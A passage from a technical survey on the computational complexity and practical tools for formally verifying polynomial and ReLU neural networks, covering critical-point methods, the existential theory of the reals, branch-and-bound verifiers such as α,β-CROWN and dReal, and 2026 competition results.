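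James Davenport and Joos Heintz showed in 1988 that eliminating quantifiers can require this much time in the worst case, because the resulting formula can be that long. Their examples alternate between "for all" and "there exists" many times. A bound on a network's output needs only "for all", and for such claims there is a better method.

### Searching only the critical points

On a closed and bounded domain, an output p exceeds c somewhere exactly when its maximum is greater than c. If p reaches its maximum in the interior, it does so at a critical point, where every partial derivative of p is zero. In that case, it is enough to find the critical points and evaluate p at the real ones in the domain.

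A quartic in n inputs has n partial derivatives of degree 3. By Bézout's theorem, n generic equations of degree 3, meaning equations with almost any choice of coefficients, have 3ⁿ complex solutions. The partial derivatives of a generic quartic also have 3ⁿ common complex zeros.

A point x on the unit sphere is a critical point of a quartic form p if the gradient of p at x is a multiple of x. If we write p(x) = T(x, x, x, x) for a symmetric tensor T, the condition becomes T(x, x, x, ·) = λx, and x is called an eigenvector of T. If λ is not zero, multiplying x by either square root of 1/λ turns the condition into T(x, x, x, ·) = x. This is again a system of n cubic equations, with 3ⁿ solutions for a generic form. One solution is x = 0, and the others form (3ⁿ − 1)/2 pairs x and −x. Dustin Cartwright and Bernd Sturmfels proved the corresponding formula for every degree.

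For x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, the formula gives four pairs. They are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, up to sign, with values 1, 1, ½ and ½. There can be no others, so the maximum on the circle is 1 and the minimum is ½.

On a box, the maximum may also lie on a face, where some inputs are fixed at a limit. A face with k free inputs has up to 3^k critical points. Each input is at its lower limit, at its upper limit or free, so all the faces together have up to (1 + 1 + 3)ⁿ = 5ⁿ critical points.

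| Inputs | Quartic, all space: 3ⁿ | Quartic form, sphere: (3ⁿ − 1)/2 | Quartic, box: 5ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 25 |
| 5 | 243 | 121 | 3,125 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 29,524 | 9,765,625 |
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 95 trillion |
| 784 | 10³⁷⁴ | 6 × 10³⁷³ | 10⁵⁴⁸ |

The counts include complex points, which cannot be inputs, but an algebraic method has to process them too because the equations don't separate them from the real ones. A standard way is to choose a linear combination of the inputs that takes a different value at every critical point. These values are the roots of a single polynomial in one variable, and the coordinates of each critical point are rational functions of its root. The method then checks whether this polynomial, which has degree up to 29,524 for ten inputs on the sphere, has a real root whose critical point gives a value of p above c.

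Trained networks are often not generic. A flat direction, for example, produces infinitely many critical points. One remedy is to change the polynomial slightly. *$\exists \mathbb{R} \subseteq \textsf{CH}$* (Meiburg, 2026) adds a tiny multiple of x₁⁶ + … + x_n⁶ to a quartic. Setting the gradient to zero then expresses each x_i⁵ as a polynomial of degree at most 3, and such a system has exactly 5ⁿ complex solutions, counted with multiplicity. If the multiple is small enough, these solutions still determine the answer to the original question.

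Similar ideas work for any system of polynomial constraints. Dima Grigoriev and Nicolai Vorobjov gave the first singly exponential algorithm in 1988, and James Renegar (1992) and Saugata Basu, Richard Pollack and Marie-Françoise Roy (1996) improved it. For s polynomials of degree at most d in n variables, the 1996 algorithm takes about s^(n+1) · d^O(n) arithmetic operations to decide whether a solution exists. A box with ten inputs and one output has 11 polynomials, so s^(n+1) alone is 11¹¹, or about 2.9 × 10¹¹. If the sentence alternates between blocks of "for all" variables and blocks of "there exists" variables, the exponent is roughly the product of the block sizes.

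It is unclear how far the exponent could be reduced. The reduction from independent sets uses one input per vertex, so the Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied that deciding nonnegativity of quartics takes time exponential in n. That hypothesis is false. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation than the two from October. The weaker Satisfiability Hypothesis still rules out running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)) for every ε > 0.

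### The existential theory of the reals

The class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, contains every problem that reduces in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Deciding whether a polynomial network violates a bound is such a problem. Every problem in NP is also in ∃ℝ, since the equation x² = x forces x to be 0 or 1.

Two bilinear layers already capture the full difficulty of this class. Meiburg starts from a known result that one can rewrite every such system so that its variables lie between ½ and 2 and its only constraints have the forms x = 1, x + y = z and xy = 1. Two extra variables enforce the range of each x through the equations 2x − 1 = 2u² and 2 − x = v². Moving everything to one side gives a list of polynomials f_i of degree at most 2. A bilinear layer with a constant input computes them, and a second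 layer squares them and adds up the results:

F = f₁² + … + f_m².

F has a zero exactly when the original system has a solution, and the coordinates of any zero lie between -2 and 2. Deciding whether a two-layer network is strictly positive on a box is therefore as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial system has no solution. If F is the margin between two classes, this is the usual robustness question.

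### Why a counterexample may have no short description

With real inputs, unlike ±1 inputs, the point that refutes a false claim can be too complicated to write down. Suppose the output is

(x₁² − 2)² + (x₂² − x₁)² + … + (x_n² − x_{n−1})²

and the claim is that it is always positive. It is zero only where x₁ = √2, x₂ is a square root of x₁, and so on, with every input except the last positive. The last coordinate is plus or minus the 2ⁿ-th root of 2. It is irrational, and every polynomial with integer coefficients that has it as a root has degree at least 2ⁿ. For this chain, the polynomial t^(2ⁿ) − 2 happens to be short. When the equations mix the inputs, the corresponding polynomial usually has about as many terms as its degree, which is over a billion for 30 inputs.

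If a point violates a claim by a positive amount, nearby points with fractional coordinates violate it too, but repeated squaring, as in the earlier nonconvex quartic, can also make those coordinates too long to write down. For example, a bilinear layer with a constant input can have outputs x₁ − 2, x₂ − x₁², …, x_n − x_{n−1}². The claim that every input makes at least one output zero or negative is false, but when n = 31, the last coordinate of any counterexample has more than a billion binary digits. ReLU networks avoid this problem because their pieces are linear, so a false claim about them has a counterexample with short fractional coordinates.

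For this reason, it is not known whether ∃ℝ is contained in NP. John Canny proved in 1988 that ∃ℝ is contained in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory but possibly exponential time. The same holds for sentences with any fixed number of alternations between the two quantifiers, according to *The complexity landscape of robust (integer) linear programming* (2026). One alternation is enough for many design questions, such as whether some bias makes the output nonnegative at every input. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists robustness among three common reasons why a problem needs a second quantifier.

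### A better bound from October 2026

PSPACE remained the best general bound for almost four decades. The improvement uses the counting hierarchy, which is built from majority questions. A majority question is whether more than half of all strings of some polynomial length pass a polynomial-time test. At each higher level, the test can use answers to questions from the level below. The hierarchy contains NP and coNP and lies inside PSPACE.

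Andrews, Garg and Schost showed in *Hilbert's Nullstellensatz is in the Counting Hierarchy* (2026) that the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a complex solution is in the counting hierarchy. *Intractability of Hilbert's Nullstellensatz implies algebraic hardness of permanent* (June 2026) still lists the same question for real solutions as open.

On 6 October, OpenAI released a proof that the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists as "Existential–universal real sentences in the counting hierarchy". As Meiburg describes the theorem, deciding whether a real sentence is true belongs to the counting hierarchy for every fixed number of alternating quantifier blocks. The proof gives level 9w + 17 for w blocks, and so level 26 for ∃ℝ, which has one block. Meiburg's manuscript from a week earlier, written almost entirely by ChatGPT, places ∃ℝ in level 4.

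OpenAI shared Lean formalisations of many, but not all, of the proofs in its release. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results by 10 October. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Meiburg's manuscript gives a second proof of this theorem, which he describes as very similar to the first.

Meiburg's proof starts from the 5ⁿ critical points and multiplies the values of a polynomial w over all of them, including the non-real ones. If w is negative at the real points that would make the answer "yes", positive at the other real points, and nonzero at the non-real ones, then the product is negative exactly when an odd number of real points qualify. The non-real points don't affect the sign because they come in conjugate pairs, which contribute positive factors. An even number of qualifying points would give a positive product, just as none would,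 so the algorithm also guesses a short list of extra sign conditions that singles out one qualifying point. The product has exponentially many digits, but a fixed number of nested majority questions can determine its sign without writing it out.

This limits how hard these problems can be. If we could count the solutions of a logical formula in polynomial time, the counting hierarchy would equal P, and we could also decide every polynomial network's bounds in polynomial time. It doesn't make verification faster, though, and Fortnow (2026) notes in *Open No More* that nothing in OpenAI's release brings P versus NP closer to an answer.

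Meiburg places some related problems lower in the hierarchy. Deciding whether a semidefinite program has a solution, with no numerical tolerance, is in level 3. The searches for sums of squares at a fixed degree are problems of this kind, although solvers allow a tolerance in practice.

### What solvers handle in practice

In practice, people use CAD rather than the methods that are faster in theory. Hoon Hong estimated in 1991 that for two quadratics in two variables, Renegar's algorithm would take more than a million years, while CAD took seconds. The constants hidden in d^O(n) matter more than the double exponential when n is 2. Programs that compute a full CAD, such as QEPCAD and the routines in Mathematica and Maple, can rarely solve nontrivial problems with more than four or five variables.

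Solvers such as Z3 often avoid the full decomposition. Dejan Jovanović and Leonardo de Moura's 2012 algorithm for Z3 assigns values to the variables one at a time. When no value is left for the next variable, it projects only the polynomials responsible for the conflict and excludes a cell around the failed assignment. This can handle many more variables if each constraint involves only a few of them. The gain is likely to be small for dense networks, because their closed form usually involves every input in one polynomial.

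Another option is to accept a small tolerance δ. Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke introduced δ-complete decision procedures in 2012. Given a system of constraints on a box, such a procedure returns either "unsat", meaning that the original system has no solution, or "δ-sat", meaning that the system has a solution after every constraint is loosened by δ. If only the loosened system has a solution, the procedure may return either answer.

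To prove p ≤ c, one asks the solver for an input with p > c. If it returns "unsat", no such input exists and the bound is proved. For p = x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ on the unit circle and δ = 0.001, the solver is guaranteed to prove p ≤ 1.01. The loosened constraints allow x₁² + x₂² to reach 1.001, so p is at most 1.001² ≈ 1.002, which is below the loosened threshold of 1.01 − δ = 1.009. For the exact bound p ≤ 1, the solver may return "δ-sat", because p comes within δ of exceeding 1.

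The tolerance also removes the need for long counterexamples. On a fixed box, if moving each input by at most η changes every constraint by less than δ, a counterexample rounded to multiples of η still satisfies the loosened system. For polynomials in closed form, the rounded coordinates are short, so every "δ-sat" answer to the question "unsat or δ-sat?" has a short proof. The method also works for exponentials and other computable functions, so it covers softmax.

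The solver dReal implements this with interval arithmetic. It computes bounds on each constraint over a box, discards the parts that cannot contain a solution, and splits what remains. This works well on a test problem of Hong's, which is to prove that x₁x₂⋯x_n ≤ 1 whenever x₁² + … + x_n² < 1. The constraint puts every input between −1 and 1, so the product cannot exceed 1. Interval arithmetic proves this in one step for any n, while a full CAD would need n − 1 projections.

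When the intervals are not this tight, splitting takes a lot of computation. Cutting each of ten inputs into ten pieces gives 10 billion boxes. The successful applications therefore tend to have few variables. Gao, Soonho Kong and Clarke tested dReal on roughly 900 inequalities from the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, typically in about six variables, and it proved most of them. In 2019, Ya-Chien Chang, Nima Roohi and Gao used it to check stability proofs that small neural networks had learned for control systems with up to six state variables.

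## Searching by branch and bound, compared with ReLU networks

Branch and bound applies to both polynomial and ReLU networks. The solver dReal uses it, splitting a box of inputs into smaller boxes until interval arithmetic settles each one. Most neural network verifiers also use it, but with sharper bounds, so they need fewer splits. So far it has handled much larger ReLU networks than polynomial ones, partly because a single split makes a ReLU unit linear and partly because researchers have put far more work into tools for ReLU networks.

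### Splitting the input box

Suppose the claim is that a margin g is positive at every point of a box. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, describe the search as a loop:

1. Pick a box from the list and compute a lower and an upper bound on g there.
2. If the lower bound is positive, discard the box, because the claim holds on it.
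3. If the upper bound is negative, stop, because every point of the box is a counterexample.
4. Otherwise split the box, for instance by halving one side, and put the parts on the list.

If the list is empty, the search has proved the claim. Many verifiers also look for counterexamples with gradient descent, which is often faster than waiting for an upper bound to become negative.

Interval arithmetic gives the simplest bounds. If a lies between a₁ and a₂, and b lies between b₁ and b₂, then ab lies between the smallest and the largest of the four products a₁b₁, a₁b₂, a₂b₁ and a₂b₂. Applying this rule and a similar one for weighted sums layer by layer bounds a polynomial network's outputs over a whole box of inputs, and takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

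These bounds are loose because the product rule ignores that a and b depend on the same inputs. Take g(x) = x(x − 1) + 0.3 on the interval from 0 to 1, where the true minimum is 0.05. The first factor lies between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 0, so the rule gives g ≥ −0.7. Repeatedly halving the interval proves that g is positive, but it takes eight pieces, and those nearest the minimum have width 1/16.

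The error of an interval bound shrinks at least in proportion to the width of the box, so the search ends unless the minimum is exactly zero. Exact real algebra can still decide that case. But halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image once gives about 10²³⁶ boxes, so for images the bound on the original box has to be almost good enough.

### A convex lower bound

Abad Rocamora, Sahin and colleagues (2022), in *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks*, built what they describe as the first verifier for polynomial networks. It uses a bound from the global optimisation literature of the 1990s. On a box with l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i, let

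g_α(x) = g(x) + α Σ_i (x_i − l_i)(x_i − u_i), with α ≥ 0.

Inside the box no product in the sum is positive, so g_α ≤ g. The added term contributes 2αI to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The function g_α is therefore convex in the box if no eigenvalue of the Hessian of g is below −2α there, and gradient descent can then find its minimum. The absolute value of the added term is at most α Σ_i (u_i − l_i)²/4, so halving every side of the box divides this limit on the error by four, whereas the error of an interval bound may only halve.

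The earlier margin m(x) = x₁² − x₂² shows how well this can work. Take a box of half-width ε around the test input (2, 0). The Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2, so α = 1 is enough, and

m_α(x) = x₁² + (x₁ − 2)² − 2ε².

For ε ≤ 1, its minimum on the box is 4 − 4ε, at x₁ = 2 − ε. This is also the true minimum of m, because m takes this value at a corner of the box, where the added term is zero. Interval arithmetic applied to the product (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂) gives a lower bound of only 4(1 − ε)². At ε = 0.9, the two bounds are 0.4 and 0.04.

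To find α for a larger network, Abad Rocamora and colleagues first use interval arithmetic to compute matrices L and U of lower and upper bounds on the Hessian's entries. They then form a matrix M by taking the midpoint ½(L + U) and subtracting from each diagonal entry half the sum of U − L along its row. If H is any Hessian within these bounds, H − M is diagonally dominant and has no negative eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue of M is therefore a lower bound on the eigenvalues of every such Hessian.

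For colour images with 27,648 inputs, the matrix has 764 million entries. The verifier never stores it, because the network's factored form allows fast multiplication of the matrix by a vector. Repeated multiplication gives the largest absolute eigenvalue, and α is half of that. This α can be larger than necessary. If g is already convex, α = 0 would be enough, but the method still adds a term.

Both numerical steps err on the unsafe side. Repeated multiplication approaches the eigenvalue from below, and gradient descent approaches the minimum from above. A rigorous proof would need a verified value of α and a lower bound on the minimum from the convex function's tangent plane at the point where the descent stops.

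### Experiments on polynomial networks

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested networks in which each layer after the first multiplies the hidden vector entrywise by a linear function of the original input, then adds the hidden vector to the product. The degree therefore grows by one per layer, instead of doubling as in a stack of bilinear layers. They used images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and STL-10 (larger photographs). Each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to ε.

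The first experiment compared the branch-and-bound verifier with Gurobi, a commercial solver that can minimise nonconvex quadratics exactly, on networks of degree 2 with 16 hidden units. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 1/255, both methods verified 277 of the 460 correctly classified images and found counterexamples for the other 183. Branch and bound reportedly took 1.0 seconds and Gurobi 250 seconds. On MNIST with ε = 0.05, branch and bound was still faster, at 1.4 seconds against 6.3, but it left 12 images undecided within its limit of 60 seconds per rival class, while Gurobi decided all of them. On STL-10, Gurobi ran out of memory.

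The second experiment used more accurate convolutional networks and replaced the convex bound with two alternatives. Interval bounds verified no images. The table compares the convex bound with DeepT-Fast, which also tracks linear dependencies between hidden units. The "limit" column is an upper bound on the share of images any verifier could certify.

| Images, degree | ε | Accuracy | DeepT-Fast | Convex bound | Limit | Time, convex bound |
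|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 | 0.026 | 98.6% | 59.7% | 92.9% | 94.8% | 69 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2 | 2/255 | 63.5% | 1.4% | 25.4% | 27.5% | 89 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 1/255 | 62.6% | 19.5% | 45.5% | 46.7% | 275 s |
| CIFAR-10, 4 | 2/255 | 62.6% | 0.5% | 16.5% | 30.5% | 224 s |
| STL-10, 4 | 1/255 | 38.1% | 14.7% | 21.7% | 21.9% | 2,481 s |

The convex bound comes close to the limit in most rows, except for the degree-4 network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where 14% of the images remain undecided. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that their method does not scale to high degrees and is still far from being able to verify the best-performing deep polynomial networks.

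### Bernstein coefficients and distances to the boundary

One later line of work changes the network's activation functions to make bounding easier. Each is a learned polynomial in one variable, stored as its Bernstein coefficients on an interval. The Bernstein basis functions are nonnegative on that interval and add up to 1, so the polynomial's values there lie between its smallest and largest coefficients. For example, on the interval from 0 to 1, x(x − 1) + 0.3 has coefficients 0.3, −0.2 and 0.3, so it is at least −0.2.

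Splitting the interval in half only requires averaging neighbouring coefficients. The left half has coefficients 0.3, 0.05 and 0.05, and the right half has the same coefficients in reverse order. One split therefore proves that the minimum is exactly 0.05. Interval arithmetic needed eight pieces to prove just that the function is positive.

*BernBRS* (2026) uses this property to bound the inputs that can lead to given outputs. According to the paper, computing the new coefficients after a split takes on the order of n² operations for degree n. Each new coefficient is an average of old ones, so splitting never makes the bounds worse. The method handles one activation at a time. The Bernstein form of a whole network of degree d in m inputs would have up to (d + 1)ᵐ coefficients.

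Alexandr and colleagues compute, without splitting, the distance from a test input ξ to the nearest point x where two classes i and j tie. At this point, x − ξ is usually a multiple of the gradient of f_i − f_j. Together with the tie condition f_i(x) = f_j(x), this gives n + 1 polynomial equations in x and the multiplier. Their algorithm starts from a system with known solutions, gradually deforms it into this one and follows every solution numerically. For the margin x₁² − x₂² and the test input (2, 0), the real solutions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), both at distance √2, the radius found earlier.

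The equations miss a nearest point where the gradient is zero, such as the tip of the curve x₂² = x₁³, so such points need a separate check. For a generic test input, the number of complex solutions depends only on the decision boundary and serves as a measure of difficulty. This number can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. In experiments on attention layers without softmax, Alexandr and colleagues found fewer solutions than for generic cubics with the same number of inputs.

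### Why verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network is either active and passes its input on, or inactive and outputs zero. Once we fix this choice for every unit, the network is a linear function on a region defined by linear inequalities. Finding the lowest margin in that region is a linear program, which takes polynomial time.

If a claim about a ReLU network on a box is false, the activation pattern at a violating input and a solution of the linear program for that pattern form a short refutation. Deciding whether some input violates the claim is therefore in NP. Nobody has shown this for polynomial networks with real inputs.

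Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017, in the paper that introduced the Reluplex solver, that the problem is also NP-hard for ReLU networks. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) builds on their ideas. It turns a 3SAT formula with v variables and c clauses into a network with one hidden layer of c + 2v units.

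Here is one way to build such a network. Let every input x_i lie between 0 and 1. For each clause, one unit computes max(0, 1 − s), where s adds up the clause's three conditions, each written as x_i or 1 − x_i. At inputs of 0 and 1, the unit is 1 if the clause fails and 0 otherwise. Let y₁ be 1 minus the sum of these units. The other 2v units build

y₂ = Σ_i (max(0, x_i) − max(0, 2x_i − 1)),

which is zero only if every input is 0 or 1. The formula has a solution exactly when some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0.

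### Splitting on neurons and propagating linear bounds

A verifier for ReLU networks can split the range of a hidden unit instead of the range of an input. It first computes bounds l and u on the unit's input h. If l ≥ 0 or u ≤ 0, the unit is linear on the whole box. Otherwise it is unstable, and splitting into the cases h ≥ 0 and h ≤ 0 makes it linear in each. With k unstable units, there are at most 2^k cases, so the search is finite even if the minimum is exactly zero.

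Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) note in *Fast and Complete* that splitting the input has worked on small problems with few inputs but does not scale to CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 inputs. Splitting on neurons is still infeasible in the worst case, since 300 unstable units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ activation patterns. Good bounds let the search discard most of these patterns without visiting them.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, gets its bounds by working backwards from the output. The output is a linear function of the last hidden layer, and the verifier replaces every unstable unit in it by a straight line, using

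αh ≤ max(0, h) ≤ u(h − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

For a lower bound on the output, it uses the left-hand line where the unit's coefficient is positive and the right-hand line where it is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until the bound is a linear function Ax + c of the inputs. On a box of half-width ε around x₀, the minimum of that function is Ax₀ + c minus ε times the sum of the absolute values in A.

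The α in the verifier's name refers to the free slopes, which the verifier adjusts by gradient ascent. These slopes affect how tight the lower bound is. For example, the function max(0, x) − x/2 on the interval from −1 to 1 equals |x|/2, so its minimum is 0. The slopes α = 0 and α = 1 both give a lower bound of −½, but α = ½ gives 0.

The letter β refers to multipliers for the splits. In the case h ≥ 0, subtracting βh from a lower bound leaves a valid lower bound for any β ≥ 0. Minimising the result over the whole box therefore accounts for the split without describing the part of the box where h ≥ 0. The multiplier λ in the S-lemma plays the same role for a ball.

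These steps run well on graphics processors because they resemble ordinary passes through the network. Xu and colleagues measured a speed-up of about 30 times over basic branch and bound with linear programs. They also found that bound propagation with neuron splits is not complete alone, because it can fail to detect that no input satisfies a set of splits. Their verifier calls a linear programming solver to check for this when necessary.

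*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended α,β-CROWN to split units that feed into functions other than ReLU, including products and squares. For each function, the verifier computes good splitting points in advance and stores them in a table. The square shows why these splits help less than ReLU splits. On an interval of width w, the best straight lines above and below x² are parallel and enclose an area of w³/4. Splitting the interval in the middle reduces the total area to w³/16, while splitting a ReLU unit at 0 reduces the area between its bounds to zero.

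The extension helped most for strongly curved functions. On a small network with sine activations, it verified 60 of 100 hard instances, compared with 4 without branching. On a small vision transformer, which contains products, squares, divisions and exponentials as well as ReLU units, branching raised the number verified from 3 to 72, out of at most 92. But splitting only the ReLU units gave 70, so also splitting the other operations added just two.

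### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition in which the organisers run all the verifiers on equal-cost hardware. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). α,β-CROWN won the regular track in 2026, solving 3,164 of 3,373 instances by either a proof or a counterexample. Nearly a third of these instances come from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers.

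| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
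| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor measure of how hard a network is to verify. Some of the claims about VGG-16 allow only one pixel to change, whereas the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that a simpler method can verify. The power-flow benchmark is closer to polynomial networks because its networks include squares and trigonometric functions, and α,β-CROWN solved 68 of its 69 instances. No benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe consists of purely polynomial networks.

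The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 instances. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

The competition requires a counterexample for a false claim but no proof for a true one, so these results are not yet certificates. Several tools gave wrong answers or left out a required counterexample; NeuralSAT did so 94 times and α,β-CROWN once. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, but that benchmark contains few false claims, so it may not expose an unsound verifier. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a longer-term goal.

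### ReLU networks as polynomial constraints

The tools for polynomials also apply to ReLU networks. The earlier description of a unit y = max(0, x) becomes a set of polynomial constraints if we write the condition that y is 0 or x as an equation:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y(y − x) = 0.

Treating the hidden units as variables gives constraints of degree at most 2, and semidefinite and sum-of-squares methods then work without a closed form. At the lowest level, the matrix has one row for each input and each hidden unit, plus one more, which makes 2,535 rows for an MNIST network with seven layers of 250 units.

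A network with two inputs between −1 and 1 shows what this can gain. Let

y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂).

The largest value of y₁ + y₂ is 2. The straight lines used in linear relaxations give y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, so their bound is 3. Adding up the two equations y(y − x) = 0 and rearranging gives

(y₁ + y₂ − x₁)² + (y₁ − y₂ − x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² ≤ 2.

Hence y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which is also the value of the basic semidefinite relaxation. This bound is tighter than the linear bound because the semidefinite relaxation relates the two units to each other. Splitting on both units gives the exact answer after at most four linear programs.

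Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang tested this relaxation on small MNIST networks in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), letting each pixel change by up to 0.1. For a network trained to resist attacks, the semidefinite relaxation failed to certify 18% of the test images, while a linear relaxation failed on all of them. An attack found counterexamples for 9%, so at most another 9% were robust images that the semidefinite relaxation failed to certify.

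*BERN-NN* (2022) approximates each ReLU with a Bernstein polynomial. It reports tighter output ranges than α-CROWN, the version of the verifier without β, and handles networks of more than 1,000 neurons in under two minutes.

### Which kind of network is easier to certify

Polynomial networks have the advantage over ReLU networks when the network is shallow or the question is algebraic. Their second derivatives exist everywhere, which makes the convex lower bound possible. For one bilinear layer on a sphere, an eigenvalue gives the exact maximum. Comparing outputs on a few random inputs can test whether two polynomial networks of any practical depth compute the same function.

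ReLU networks have no comparable equality test, because a ReLU function can be zero everywhere except in a tiny region. With y₁ and y₂ from the 3SAT construction, the function

max(0, y₁ − c·y₂ − ½)

is zero on the whole box exactly when the formula has no solution. If there is a solution, the function equals ½ there. If there is none, moving from any input to the nearest corner changes the sum of the c clause units by at most c·y₂. That sum is at least 1 at the corner, so y₁ ≤ c·y₂ and the function is zero. Deciding whether two ReLU networks are equal on a box is therefore coNP-hard, even with only two hidden layers.

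Depth makes branch and bound harder for polynomial networks than for ReLU networks. If neither network has biases, making the input 10% longer multiplies the output of five stacked bilinear layers by 1.1³² ≈ 21, but increases the output of a ReLU network by only 10%. Errors in the bounds on early layers can grow as quickly as the output, so high degrees are hard for branch and bound. Fast growth also makes training unstable. According to *Exponential Approximation Rates and Parameter Efficiency of Learnable Bernstein Activations* (2026), gradients explode as the degree of a polynomial activation rises, a problem the Bernstein form is meant to prevent.

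The certified accuracies reported so far also favour ReLU. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, a ReLU network in the 2026 competition has an accuracy of 83.5%, and α,β-CROWN certified 66.0% of the test images. The better of the two polynomial networks from 2022 reached 63.5% accuracy and 25.4% certified accuracy. The comparison is unfair because the ReLU network was trained to be easy to certify, while the polynomial networks had ordinary training. A fair test would require training both kinds of network to the same accuracy with the same certified-training method.

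## Exploiting the structure of a particular network

NP-hardness describes the hardest networks in a family, and training may rarely produce such networks. Some structure makes certification easy, and one can look for it in the weights. But a typical network can still be hard to certify. For random quartics on a sphere, efficient search finds inputs close to the true maximum, but sum-of-squares bounds of any practical degree are far above it.

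### Structure that makes certification easier

Suppose the output of a two-layer network with 784 inputs depends on only 10 linear combinations of them, for example because the network starts with a linear map to 10 dimensions. Then p(x) = q(Ux), where q is a quartic in 10 variables and U is a 10 × 784 matrix, which we can choose to have orthonormal rows. The sum-of-squares test for q needs a Gram matrix with C(12, 2) = 66 rows, instead of 308,505 for p. The smaller test succeeds whenever the larger one does, because setting x = Uᵀz turns any sum of squares for p into one for q. The size of the smaller Gram matrix doesn't depend on the number of inputs, but it still grows with depth, to 1,001 rows for three layers and about 5.3 million for five.

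The map U sends the unit ball in 784 dimensions onto the unit ball in 10 dimensions, so the reduction also works for proofs on a ball. The reduction is less convenient for a box, because the box's image can have about 6 × 10²⁰ facets. A proof then has to use a simpler region that contains the image, which may loosen the bound.

Low rank can make it easier to maximize a quadratic output over a box, a problem that can otherwise be as hard as Max-Cut. If Q is positive semidefinite and has rank 3, xᵀQx is a convex function of three linear combinations of the inputs, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the box's three-dimensional image under those combinations. With 784 inputs, this image has at most 306,937 pairs of opposite corners, and checking them all gives the exact maximum. By contrast, the matrices that encode Max-Cut on connected graphs with n vertices have rank n − 1.

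Sparsity can help even more on binary inputs than it does in the sum-of-squares test. Suppose 784 inputs, each plus or minus one, are arranged in a row, and every term of the polynomial involves only inputs within ten consecutive positions. An algorithm can move along the row and store the best value so far for each setting of the last nine inputs. It finds the exact maximum in about 800,000 steps, whatever the polynomial's degree.

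Full symmetry, where reordering the inputs never changes the polynomial, is rarer. Networks that add up contributions from an unordered set have it, but image classifiers do not. Vlad Timofte proved in 2003 that such a quartic is nonnegative everywhere if it is nonnegative at all inputs with at most two distinct values. For 784 inputs, this leaves 392 quartics in two variables, one for each way of dividing the inputs between the two values. By Hilbert's theorem, the sum-of-squares test is exact for each of these quartics, and the test's matrix has only six rows.

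The second layer can also have low rank. In two-layer MNIST networks, Pearce and colleagues found that the second layer's matrix for each digit typically has one prominent positive eigenvalue and one prominent negative one. If it had no others, the score would be

λs² − μt², with s = xᵀAx and t = xᵀBx,

for two symmetric matrices A and B and positive numbers λ and μ. Louis Brickman proved in 1961 that on the unit sphere in three or more dimensions, the pairs (s, t) fill a convex set in the plane. For any angle θ, the largest eigenvalue of cos θ · A + sin θ · B gives a line that this set cannot cross. A hundred such lines enclose the set in a polygon. The score is convex in s, so its maximum over the polygon is on an edge, where it is a quadratic in one variable. A hundred eigenvalue computations therefore certify a bound on this quartic, and more angles bring the bound as close to the true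 maximum as desired.

### The discarded part needs its own bound

In trained networks, the remaining eigenvalues are small but not zero. But Pearce and colleagues kept only about ten per digit with little loss of accuracy. Adding noise to the images during training produced spectra of even lower rank. In a network trained to recognise images similar to a hidden target or its negative, one eigenvalue was large and the others were close to zero.

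Accuracy is an average over test images, but a certificate has to cover the input on which the discarded part is largest. Let Q = K + R, where K contains the eigenvectors we keep and R contains the ones we discard. On the unit sphere, xᵀRx is at most the largest eigenvalue of R, however many eigenvectors we discard. On the box [−1, 1]ⁿ, the bound is n times larger. Suppose the top eigenvector has eigenvalue 1 and is a pen stroke covering 50 pixels, so it contributes at most 50 on the box. A discarded eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.01, spread evenly over all 784 pixels, can contribute 7.84, which is 16% as much, even if it hardly affects any real digit.

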